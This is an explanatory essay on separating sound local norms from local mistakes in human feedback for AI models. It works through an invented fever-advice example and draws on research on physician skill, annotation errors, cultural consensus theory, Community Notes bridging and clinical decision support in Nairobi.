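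The developer could learn more by asking raters to estimate each child's chance of needing urgent care, from 0 to 100%. Applying different thresholds to these estimates would trace each community's whole curve instead of a single point. If the 200 children C's raters scored highest include 90 urgent cases, their skill is similar to A's at that point, and the difference in how many children they flag probably comes from the threshold.

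The number of urgent cases matters more than the total number of records. With 100 records and 10 urgent cases, A would miss one and B would miss four at the same rates, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

A developer who accepts C's values should still be careful about copying its 300 flags. The two radiologists in the earlier table had the same values but diagnosed 95 and 118 patients, so the right number of flags depends partly on the judge's skill. If the shared model recognises urgent cases better than C's raters do, it may be able to apply their preference for caution with fewer false alarms. It would need to learn how many unnecessary trips the community would accept to avoid one miss, and set its own threshold accordingly. This inference from the radiologist model has not been tested.

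### What other researchers hold fixed

Other studies of doctors simplify the problem by holding skill, preferences or both fixed. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) uses 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients to study when doctors order a CT scan for a blood clot in the lung. Its main model lets the threshold for ordering a scan vary between doctors but assumes that all doctors rank patients equally well. Doctors who ordered more scans found clots in a smaller share of the patients they scanned, as expected if their thresholds were lower. The average threshold was a 5.6% chance of a positive result, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points between doctors.

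They also tried a version in which some doctors could learn more than others from details missing from the records. The thresholds still varied widely, so the assumption of equal skill did not cause the variation. But equal skill would be a bad assumption for A and B, which flag the same number of cases with very different results.

The scans also revealed mistakes that doctors shared. They tended to give too little weight to a recent hospital stay and too much to a chronic lung disease with symptoms like those of a clot. They were less likely to scan Black patients than others, although Black patients had a higher risk of a clot. Abaluck and colleagues estimated that weighing the recorded risk factors correctly would more than quadruple the net benefit of scanning, while eliminating unnecessary scans would raise it by 60%. This suggests that outcomes could expose an error in AI feedback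 even when every community makes it.

Currie and MacLeod (2014), in *Diagnosing Expertise*, instead tried to measure skill in decisions about caesarean sections. Using records of about a million births in New Jersey, they first estimated how strongly each mother's medical condition called for the operation. They then fitted a separate formula for each doctor:

chance of a caesarean = F( θ (h + γ) )

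Here h is the mother's medical need, γ is the doctor's general readiness to operate, and F converts the result into a probability. The slope θ shows how strongly the doctor responds to medical need, and Currie and MacLeod treat it mainly as a measure of diagnostic skill. A one-standard-deviation increase in θ was associated with 15.5% fewer caesareans among mothers in the lower half of the risk range and 5.5% more in the upper half. A higher θ was also associated with fewer bad outcomes in both halves, which supports the view that it reflects good judgment.

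According to Chan and colleagues, the 2017 version of this study assumes that doctors all have the same preferences. The 2014 version allows doctors to respond to mothers' wishes, but a doctor who does so has a lower slope and looks less skilled. Currie and MacLeod accept this because earlier research suggested that patients' preferences explain little of the variation in caesareans. The same assumption would be risky in East. If raters there adapted their advice to what each family wanted, their choices would follow medical need less closely, and a local norm could look like poor skill.

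The measure of need also reflects standard practice in New Jersey, which was not necessarily the best. A doctor who departs from it may be making a mistake or may know something that the records omit. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2023) compared doctors' decisions to test for heart attacks with an algorithm's predictions, and used patients' later health to judge the decisions that departed from those predictions. It found that doctors tested some patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit.

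A hospital can also be right to treat at a high rate because it is especially good at the treatment. Chandra and Staiger (2020), in *Identifying Sources of Inefficiency in Healthcare*, allowed for this possibility in a study of heart attack patients. According to Chan and colleagues, their model assumes that hospitals are equally good at ranking patients by how much they would benefit, but allows the benefit itself to differ between hospitals. Some hospitals did have an advantage, but most overused the treatment, partly because they were mistaken about their own advantage. Chandra and Staiger estimated that correcting the misuse would raise the treatment's total benefit by 44%.

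For AI feedback, a real advantage of this kind would count as a local circumstance. A district with an excellent clinic might rightly send more children there, and one with experienced visiting nurses keep more at home. The developer would need evidence of how well children do in each place, because a district could overestimate its own services.

### When a false belief looks like a value

A difference in thresholds may not reflect a difference in values. Abaluck and colleagues note that their method cannot distinguish a doctor who is willing to scan low-risk patients from one who overestimates patients' risk. In the radiologist study, "preferences" also include radiologists' mistaken beliefs about their own skill.

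Suppose the withdrawn guidance leads South's raters to believe that every child's risk is half its true value. They want to send a child to the clinic if the chance of serious illness is above 5%, but they send only children whose chance is above 10%. A district that judges the risk correctly and accepts a 10% chance would make the same decisions. South's raters would still rank the children correctly, so their error would not show up as poor skill. If the guidance had instead led them to ignore a stiff neck, they would rank some very sick children too low, and that error would show on the curve.

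The raters' estimates of risk could distinguish a district that misjudged the risk from one that found it acceptable. If 10% of the children in a group turned out to be seriously ill and South's raters had estimated 5%, they underestimated the risk. Raters who had estimated 10% and still chose home care would be expressing a different view of which risks are acceptable. This is another reason to collect judgments about risk separately from judgments about advice.

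### Limits for AI feedback

Outcomes are often visible for only one of the possible choices. A child who goes to the clinic and takes antibiotics may recover without anyone learning what would have happened at home. Chan and colleagues could observe misses but not false alarms, while Abaluck and colleagues could observe the results of CT scans but not the clots that doctors missed. The CT study's method works because it counts a positive scan as a success, and a patient who isn't scanned can't have one. Abaluck and colleagues explain that this wouldn't work for a drug that prevents strokes, because a patient who takes the drug and has no stroke might not have had one without it.

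In the example of the three communities, someone already knows which 100 children needed urgent care. Even if the developer knew only what happened to the children each community did not flag, it could tell that B was less skilled than A, because each flagged 200 children from the same group and B missed more who needed urgent care. But when an AI assistant gives advice, the outcome also depends on whether the parent follows it. A child may recover because a worried parent ignored advice to stay at home.

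Raters usually judge questions from their own community, so cases are far from randomly assigned. North could flag more children and also miss more simply because more of its children have malaria. Giving every community the same cases solves that problem, but raters who are excellent at recognising malaria may have little chance to show it on cases from places without the disease. Ideally, each community would judge both a shared set of cases and a random sample of local ones, and the developer would compare skill separately for each kind of case.

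Questions of pure convention have no outcome to check, and for other questions someone still has to choose which outcomes count. In one measure, Currie and MacLeod recorded a "bad outcome" if a birth involved any of several problems, from a mother's fever to the death of the baby. This is a reasonable summary, but it gives very different harms the same weight.

The choice would matter in East as well. If the developer counts only serious illness, home care can at best match a clinic visit. If it also counts a night of lost sleep, a long journey with a sick child and a parent's lost wages, the same records may show that East's families are better off with home care.

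## Checking judgments that have no measurable outcome

No record of outcomes could settle how formally an assistant should address a grandmother, or how bluntly it should give a parent bad news. Even for fever advice, a district may never have recorded what happened to the children. A developer can still look for mistakes by asking raters to explain their judgments, comparing those judgments with other people's, and giving raters facts they may lack. Nobody appears to have used these checks to separate local norms from local errors in AI feedback, so what follows about North, East and South is an inference.

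### A second look at one's own reasons

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset whose raters checked their own work. Four people read 500 pairs of English sentences and decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false, or did neither. They could choose more than one label but had to explain each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each explanation made sense.

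A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation. In one pair, the first sentence said a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said it could cost as much as $5. One rater called the second sentence true and another called it false. Both later rejected their own explanations. That left only "neither", which fits because the lowest price doesn't determine the highest. Two of the other three raters accepted the explanation for "false", so checking only with the other raters would have missed that error.

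The raters stood by 89% of their 1,933 explanations. Of the 878 labels they had given the 500 pairs, 129 turned out to be errors. Much of the disagreement remained after these were removed, with an average of 1.5 labels per pair.

Other annotators' opinions were only a moderate guide to which labels were errors. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels from fewest to most approvals by other annotators, 47 of the top 100 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. GPT-4, a 2023 model that also saw the explanations, found 46, and the best older automatic method, which did not see them, found about 24. Today's models would probably do better.

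Errors may also be a minority of the disagreements in AI feedback. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a position paper by Xu, Santosh and Plank, cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors.

For fever advice, raters could explain each choice and later judge anonymous reasons from every district. This would catch slips, such as a misread temperature, but would probably miss South's main mistake, as would any check of consistency. Even in VariErr, raters often stood by reasons that most of their colleagues rejected. Of the 153 explanations for "neither" that either the rater who wrote them or most colleagues rejected, the writer still accepted 92.

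South's nurse might change her mind if she read in another district's reasons that the guidance had been withdrawn. But East's raters would read those reasons too, and might drop a sound preference because most people seemed to disagree with it. The developer should therefore hide the raters' names and how many of them gave each reason.

### One right answer or several

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the VariErr judgments to test whether a task behaves as if it had one right answer or several. They modelled the probability P that one person (the judge) accepts another person's label and explanation (the labeller's):

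log( P / (1 − P) ) = constant + labeller + judge + item + pair

The item term is high for labels on easy sentence pairs, which everyone tends to accept. The pair term is high when one judge accepts a particular labeller's reasons unusually often. If most of the variation lies between items, people probably share one idea of the right answer and find some cases hard. If it lies between labellers and between judge-labeller pairs, people may have different ideas of the right answer.

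| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the judge is | 1.16 |
| How hard the item is | 0.94 |
| How well the judge and labeller match | 0.23 |
| How acceptable the labeller's work is in general | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that several truths describe the task better than one, but their figures look more mixed. By their own criteria, the labeller and pair variances should be much larger than the item variance, but both are smaller. The largest source of variance is how strict the judge is, and a strict judge may have the same idea of the right answer as everyone else. The 16 pairs also include each of the four people judging their own work, and if people tend to approve of their own reasons, that would raise the pair variance.

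Chew and colleagues also found that, on ambiguous items, raters had nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but their odds of later rejecting their own label were about a third lower. This result is more suggestive, because people with stable but different readings of a sentence would behave this way. The ninefold figure is partly circular, though, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of the ratings.

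They also warn that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training, and that experts and novices may form separate clusters. South presents this difficulty because its nurses would accept one another's reasons and reject those from other districts, as would East's. The test could show that each district has a consistent view, but it would give the withdrawn guidance the same standing as the families' wishes.

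### Acceptable answers and preferred answers

A rater who picks one answer over another may think that both are fine. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person might say 1957, the year Malaya did, and another might say 1963, the year Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined Malaya to form Malaysia. A forced choice between these answers treats the one not picked like a wrong answer.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, therefore asked about acceptability instead. Twenty Malaysians judged AI-written replies to 107 questions about local life, such as how to handle the use of Malay in a private company. Each question had three replies and three judges, who marked each reply as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. For 79% of the questions, at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more judges. Training on a single winning reply for those questions would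 discard other replies that most judges accepted.

The 79% figure doesn't show that people agreed on which replies were acceptable. Participants approved 65% of all replies, and if each of them had approved replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. A more informative result is that individuals accepted more than one reply 70% of the time, which a forced choice would have concealed. The instruction that there was no single correct answer may have encouraged this.

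Asking raters both what they prefer and what they find acceptable could help with East and South. Suppose that only 30% of raters in the nine ordinary districts prefer home care for a mild fever, but 85% find it acceptable. Most outsiders would then regard East's preference for home care as reasonable. If only 5% preferred home care for a feverish baby with a stiff neck and 8% found it acceptable, South's choice would need an explanation. In terms of Coyne's three models, acceptability ratings are evidence about which answers are sound, and preference ratings are evidence about what people want.

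Outsiders can misjudge what is acceptable elsewhere. Raters who have never seen malaria might reject North's same-day blood test as needless. They might also approve of something harmful because they don't want to criticise another community's customs. The question should therefore state the local facts, and raters should be able to answer "I don't know".

### A test without an answer key

A community's members are usually the best authority on its customs, but some know them better than others. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, simultaneously estimates the community's answers and how well each member knows them. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, compare this to working out a test's answer key while grading the test-takers against it.

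In the simplest version, for yes-or-no questions, a person either knows the community's answer or guesses by tossing a coin. If D is the proportion of answers a person knows, then for any two people

2 × (proportion of matching answers) − 1 = D₁ × D₂

Suppose three people answer many questions about local manners. Anna and Ben match on 86% of them, Anna and Carla on 81.5%, and Ben and Carla on 78%. The products of each pair's values are then 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, which is only possible if Anna's value is 0.9, Ben's is 0.8 and Carla's is 0.7. The theory calls these values "competence". The estimated answer key is a vote that gives more weight to more competent people.

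This works only if everyone is answering from the same key. Later versions allow for several cultures, each with its own key, and estimate which one each person belongs to. In the version that Gürkan and Suchow build on, for answers on a continuous scale, person i's answer to question k is

answer = a_i × (T_k + error) + b_i

where T_k is the answer in that person's culture. The typical size of the error is the question's difficulty divided by the person's competence. The terms a_i and b_i allow for people who use the ends of the scale more than others do, or who mark everything high. With this model, a developer could compare East's raters with East's own key, so they would not look incompetent merely for differing from the other districts.

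Gürkan and Suchow added a neural network that lets the model predict a culture's answer to a question nobody has asked yet. The extended model predicted the degree of consensus on subjects such as risk, healthy food and humour better than earlier versions. This could be useful for AI feedback, because most communities will have rated only a small fraction of the questions that users ask.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to language models. They asked ten models, with six versions of each prompt, to answer the World Values Survey as people in ten countries would. For each of 12 subject areas, they estimated one answer key for the models and another for the people. In the countries they classed as multicultural, the two keys matched on every question about religious values, compared with 80% in the other countries. The keys matched on only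 about 30% of the questions about economic values.

In both areas, the models agreed with one another more than people did. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because Pothugunta and Lalor set the models to give their most predictable answers. But a developer who used models in place of a community's raters could still find a firm consensus that the community does not have.

In some areas, models also scored higher on competence than the average person. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that this only means the models' answers were closer to the majority's, not that the models knew the culture better. The same warning applies when a whole community makes a mistake. If nearly every nurse in South follows the withdrawn guidance, that guidance becomes the answer key under the theory, so those nurses get high scores and the one nurse who has read the current guidance appears to be the least competent.

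### When the local standard fails

Wikipedia has had two well-known failures of this kind. Each language edition largely governs itself, and its volunteer editors elect administrators who can block other people. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, published an assessment of the Croatian edition by an outside expert, who found that a group of administrators had effectively controlled it from at least 2011 to 2020. They slanted articles towards Croatian nationalism, played down the crimes of the country's fascist regime in the Second World War, and blocked editors who objected.

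Errors in the Scots edition of Wikipedia lasted for years because hardly anyone who knew the language well was around to object. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written more than 20,000 of its articles, apparently in good faith. Many were essentially English with Scots-looking spellings.

Cultural consensus theory would probably have missed both problems. In the Croatian edition, the remaining editors would have agreed with one another because the administrators had driven out many who disagreed. In the Scots edition, most of the available answers could have reflected guesses or one person's habits.

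Neither edition's content was a fair guide to what Croatian or Scots speakers in general would have accepted. A developer should therefore find out who is missing from a community's raters, including people who left or whom managers removed. In South, it would be worth consulting nurses who had stopped rating, and families who had never been asked, before treating the raters' agreement as the district's view.

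### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Agreement is harder to dismiss when it comes from people who rarely agree. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, relies on this idea. Volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a rule known as bridging.

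Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's original name, described how it works. The system predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

μ is a general starting level and i_u is the rater's leniency. The viewpoint term, f_u × f_n, is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side of the main disagreement and negative if they are on opposite sides. The common term, i_n, is the helpfulness left over after viewpoint and leniency account for as much as they can. The system estimates all these numbers from the ratings and penalizes large values, five times more heavily for μ, i_u and i_n than for f_u and f_n. A note therefore needs support from both sides to get a high common term. It appears in public if that term is at least 0.40.

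Suppose μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for every rater, and two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp finds a note helpful, but only 20% of the second camp does. Ignoring the penalties, the note's common term is 0.3 and its viewpoint number is 0.4, since 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2. If 90 of its 100 raters come from the first camp, 92% of them find it helpful, which would have met the earlier rule's 84% requirement, but under bridging the note stays hidden. A note that 75% of each camp found helpful would have a common term of 0.45 and would appear.

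In a survey experiment, people who saw notes chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. So in this setting, agreement across camps suggested that a note was informative as well as popular.

The rule also leaves most posts that have notes without a visible one: only about 13% display a note, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) report in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. They also had ten people judge 160 notes from before and after X adopted bridging in 2022. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.155). *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the feature across languages, points out that bridging may neglect contentious claims that are clearly true or false.

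A sound local norm would fail the test for a similar reason. If everyone in North but only 20% of raters elsewhere approve of a same-day blood test, the arithmetic is the same as for the hidden note. The model would treat North's support as a viewpoint and give the advice a common term of 0.3. East's preference for home care and South's mistake would get the same result if they divided raters in the same way. Failing the test is therefore not evidence of error. Passing is good evidence that an answer appeals beyond one community, but an error that all the communities share would also pass easily.

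If the question mentioned malaria, raters elsewhere might also support the blood test, which would raise its common term. The same approach might work for values if raters judged whether home care was reasonable for a family that wanted it and faced no extra risk. South's preference would be less likely to gain support if the question described the child's symptoms.

### More than one kind of disagreement

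X's model places everyone on a single line that roughly corresponds to left and right in politics. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 213 million ratings and found that adding a second line improved its predictions of ratings not used to fit it. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding a third line barely improved the predictions.

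They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. Among these, X had published 71.5% of the notes that caused the least disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. A model with one line rates the second group as less helpful and doesn't show that people at one end of the second line liked them. Some of these notes may really have been worse. But a developer who grouped communities only by country could similarly miss a division over trust in hospitals that exists within all of them.

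Small communities can have too few raters. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, which suggests that the main obstacle was the shortage of raters rather than the bridging rule itself.

### Rewarding agreement can spoil it

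All these checks depend on people giving their own opinions. In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring raters by whether they agreed with the final verdict on a note, and new members needed a good score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

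Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that minority raters were adjusting their answers to match the expected verdict. That is plausible, but Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, in the middle of the period they studied, and the change of owner could also have affected who took part and how. Bertani and colleagues found that ratings became less divided in the months before the scoring began, which they regard as a possible benefit of bridging. In either period, the ratings alone don't show whether people became more open-minded or learned which answers win.

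Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are once the model has accounted for their viewpoint. People who consistently disagree with the majority would then keep their influence, which would protect consistent raters in South, North and East. The method also predicted new ratings better than X's method did.

### What people choose once they know the facts

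In medicine, a preference carries more weight if the patient knows the options and their risks. Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that explain these and help patients consider what matters to them. The Denver and Seattle practices where prostate surgery fell were using a decision aid, but they did not randomly choose which patients received it.

Randomized trials provide better evidence. A 2024 review by Dawn Stacey and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, combined 209 studies with 107,698 participants. Compared with people who had usual care, those who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 75% more likely to make a choice that matched their informed values.

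The effect on the choices themselves was smaller. The 2017 edition of the review reported these averages:

| Choice | Change with a decision aid | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Major elective surgery | 14% fewer chose it | 18 |
| A blood test to screen for prostate cancer | 12% fewer chose it | 10 |
| A new diabetes medicine | 65% more chose it | 4 |

The surgery result was of borderline statistical significance, and the diabetes studies were few and small. Still, the table suggests that information does not always lead people to choose less treatment. Most people who would have chosen surgery without a decision aid apparently still chose it with one, so it would be wrong to assume that unusual preferences generally come from ignorance.

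A developer could run a similar trial with raters, who would first judge a set of fever cases. A random half would then read a page of relevant facts, such as how many children with these symptoms became seriously ill at home, and when and why the health authorities withdrew the old guidance. The other half would read something unrelated. Everyone would then judge the cases again, and the second group's answers would show how much judgments change merely because people are answering again. The percentages below are invented.

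| District | Chose home care at first | After unrelated reading | After the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary districts | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| East | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| South | 70% | 70% | 50% |

The facts remove half of South's 40-point gap, which suggests that missing or outdated knowledge caused that half. East's preference hardly changes. This is the first of these checks that would clearly separate the two districts without records of what happened to their own children, but it still requires good evidence about the risks.

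The 20 points that remain in South may not reflect local values. Some nurses may not have believed the page, and others may have believed it but kept to the clinic's rules. The developer should ask the nurses what they now think the risk is, and whether they would give the same advice at another clinic. Families are the ones who will sit up all night with the child, so if the developer wants to know what families prefer, they should be the ones to read the facts and make the choice.

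### Whose facts?

Whoever writes the page can influence the result. "Of 1,000 such children, 995 recover safely at home" and "five in 1,000 become seriously ill at home" describe the same risk but may lead to different choices. The writer might also give exact figures for serious illness and leave out lost wages or the journey to the clinic. East's raters might then move towards clinic visits because the writer had chosen which harms count, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it had corrected a mistake.

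A source the developer considers neutral may not seem neutral to the raters. Notes about COVID and vaccines were among those that most divided Community Notes raters along a dimension that Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions. A page from a national health agency might persuade one community and offend another, even if both understood it equally well. The page could also be wrong for the place. For example, fever figures from a country without malaria would give North's raters a reason to abandon a sound local norm.

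These are reasons to write the page carefully, but withholding it would not make raters' judgments neutral, because South's nurses have already learned their view from an official document. Each community could check the facts against local conditions and add outcomes that matter to its families, but should not be able to remove well-supported evidence it dislikes. The page should also state the drawbacks of the developer's own standard advice.

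The developer could then test the page by randomly giving each rater one of two versions, the first written mainly by people in East and the second by people in the ordinary districts. Both would contain the same figures but differ in order and emphasis. If South's raters changed their answers about equally after reading either version, the facts would be the likely cause. If only one version changed their answers, the developer would have learned more about that version's wording than about the raters' values.

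For some questions, such as how formally to address a grandmother, there are no relevant facts to give raters. The developer can ask people in the community which forms of address they find acceptable, and those asked should include some grandmothers.

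## Deciding what the model should learn from each difference

The checks described so far will identify the cause of some differences and leave the developer with only a probability for others. Either way, the developer has to decide what to train the model on.

### From diagnosis to training

The table proposes a treatment for each kind of difference. Nobody appears to have tested these treatments as a set.

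| Cause | What the developer does | What a user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Uses the partially pooled estimate | Much the same advice as elsewhere |
| Circumstance or capacity limit | Puts the local fact in the prompt and trains on answers that fit it | Advice that changes when the fact changes |
| Value | Stores the preference in a community setting or adapter | A local default that the user can change |
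| Error | Corrects or withholds the ratings and tells the community why | Advice based on the current standard |
| Unresolved | Keeps the ratings out of the shared model for now | A statement that practice varies, with the safer advice if a mistake could be serious |

North's preference depends on malaria, so the prompt should include where the child has been in recent weeks. The family's home district is a poor substitute, because a child who left North last week may still have malaria.

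East's preference for home care could be a default that applies only when home and clinic care are medically comparable. A written setting of one or two sentences is easier to check than an adapter, which is trained on all of East's ratings and could pick up a mistake along with the value. Adapters are better for preferences that are hard to put into words, such as tone.

In South, the developer can correct a rating if current guidance gives a clear answer, as it does for a feverish baby with a stiff neck. If the raters relied on the withdrawn guidance but current guidance doesn't cover the case, the developer knows only that their reason was bad, and should withhold the rating. The developer can still use South's ratings on burns or good manners. In the invented trial where raters read the relevant facts, half of South's 40-point gap remained, and that half belongs in the last row until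 someone explains it.

Telling a parent that practice varies is honest but can be dangerous. The parent of a baby with a stiff neck might take it as permission to wait. For such a question, the assistant should begin by advising the parent to go to the clinic.

### When the cause is uncertain

If a developer can't tell whether a difference is a norm or an error, one reasonable rule is to choose the option with less expected harm. That means treating the difference as an error when

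p × L > (1 − p) × E

Here p is the probability that the difference is an error, L is the harm of learning it if it is an error, and E is the harm of erasing it if it is a norm. Rearranging the rule, we treat the difference as an error when p is greater than E / (L + E). This is the same threshold the radiologist uses to diagnose pneumonia, with L in place of the harm of a miss and E in place of the harm of a false alarm.

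The numbers below are invented, and only the ratio of L to E affects each decision.

| Local preference | p | L | E | Expected harm of learning it | Expected harm of erasing it | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a feverish baby with a stiff neck at home | 20% | 500 | 20 | 100 | 16 | 4% |
| Test for malaria the same day | 20% | 20 | 500 | 4 | 400 | 96% |
| Address grandmothers more formally | 50% | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 80% |

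The developer should overrule the first preference, even though it is probably not an error, and keep the other two. The high stakes are a reason to follow the majority on the stiff neck but to keep North's blood test, because erasing a sound norm there would leave children with untreated malaria.

With a threshold of 4%, if every difference the developer overruled had exactly a 4% chance of being an error, the developer would overrule about 25 norms for each error stopped. The developer should therefore tell the community that overruling its practice is a precaution and that nobody has found the practice to be wrong.

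Even with the better choice, the expected harm is 16 for the stiff neck, 4 for the malaria test and 0.5 for the grandmother. A perfect review could prevent at most that much harm, so if the three questions are equally common, reviewers should see the stiff neck question first.

The harm of learning an error also depends on where the model learns it. Suppose L is 4 and E is 8 within one district. The threshold for adding the preference to that district's adapter is 8/12, or 67%. If the shared model learned the preference instead and gave the same advice in twelve districts of equal size, L would be 48 and the threshold would fall to 14%. The threshold should probably be even lower, because even a sound norm can cause harm in districts where it doesn't fit.

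The rule's weakness is that someone has to supply the numbers, so a developer who dislikes a practice can justify overruling it by choosing a large enough L. One safeguard is to fix L and E for each type of question before anyone sees which districts hold which view.

### Does the model use the context it receives?

Supplying local facts helps only if the model acts on them. In November 2026, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, using BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians that has US and International editions. They built 731 patient cases around points where the two editions differ, each with a US and an International version. Seven of Google's Gemini models then proposed what to do, and one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded all the answers against the edition for the case's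 region. The table shows average adherence, and its first two rows are calculated from the reported changes.

| What the model received | US cases | International cases |
|---|---|---|
| The region only | 69% | 58% |
| The region and web search results | 69% | 62% |
| The region and the matching guideline | 82.4% | 77.0% |

The region's name alone was weak context. Models given only that sometimes used British terms, such as a 999 transfer, while still applying criteria more typical of the United States. A developer who only labels a question "North" may get the same result, so they should also state in the prompt that malaria is common there and that a child with a fever needs a test the same day.

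Even with the right guideline, the models missed about a fifth of these cases. The cases were hard by design, since each depended on a detail that differs between regions, so the figures don't measure the models' general medical accuracy. The length of the guidelines was probably part of the problem. In a separate set of 3,200 US cases, every model did better with a condensed excerpt than with the full guideline, and the best reached 96.2%.

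Finding the right excerpt is harder before the patient has a diagnosis. When the best model chose up to five guidelines by title, it included the right one in 97.3% of treatment cases but only 56.1% of diagnosis cases. A parent's question about a fever is usually a diagnosis case.

Context can also make answers worse. Giving models the wrong region's guideline lowered their adherence below the level they reached with no guideline, and an outdated edition did the same in a separate test of recent changes. If South supplied its withdrawn guidance as local context, the model would probably follow it, so someone has to check the context as carefully as the ratings.

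Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that both editions come from one publisher and mainly reflect wealthy countries' health systems. The gap in the models' performance between Nairobi and New York could be larger.

### An assistant for clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried supplying context in real care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied its tool AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible errors. Green means no concern, yellow gives advice, and red marks an alert the clinician must read before continuing. Penda gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a prompt describing local disease patterns, Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own procedures, instead of fine-tuning a model.

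Penda also had to decide which local habits to accept. In early tests, the tool gave red alerts too often because clinicians recorded only brief patient histories. Penda's staff thought these alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too big a change in how clinicians worked, so they chose a more lenient threshold. They kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, and stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics didn't have.

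The tests were missing because capacity was limited. The brief histories are harder to classify, since they could reflect a convention, a shortage of time or a poor standard. Clinicians with the tool later made 32% fewer history-taking errors than those without it, which suggests that the brief histories were at least partly a shortcoming.

The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A panel of 108 physicians, only 29 of them from Kenya, decided what counted as an error in a sample of 5,666 visits. OpenAI selected the panel, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians knew that the visits took place in Kenya and what resources the clinics had, but not which clinicians had used the tool. When two of them rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether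 it contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Clinicians generally liked AI Consult, but some wanted it to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely, for instance on meningitis, and to suggest drugs available locally. Their feedback and Google's evaluation both suggest that a good prompt achieves much of the adaptation but not all of it.

A later randomized trial of nearly the same tool used local judges. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 Penda patients and relied on six family physicians registered in Kenya, each with at least ten years' experience there. Two independently reviewed each possible treatment failure, and a third decided if they could not agree. These physicians also rated treatment plans better when clinicians had the tool, so the earlier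 improvement probably did not just reflect foreign preferences.

The effect on patients was less clear. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The Kenyan panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but it considered the clinician's decision to follow or ignore the advice justified in only 28% of cases. Local reviewers can evidently be strict about local habits, at least when the reviewers come from outside the clinics under review.

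### Who should decide?

Disputed cases could go to the community itself, to outsiders or to a mixed panel.

| Reviewers | What they are likely to recognise | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| People from the community | Local facts, families' wishes, and harms that are invisible from a distance | Mistakes that everyone there shares |
| Outsiders | Withdrawn guidance and other mistakes that local people take for granted | Local limits, and the oddity of their own habits |
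| A mixed panel, with a right of reply for the community | Most of the above, if members speak freely | Mistakes that the whole panel shares |

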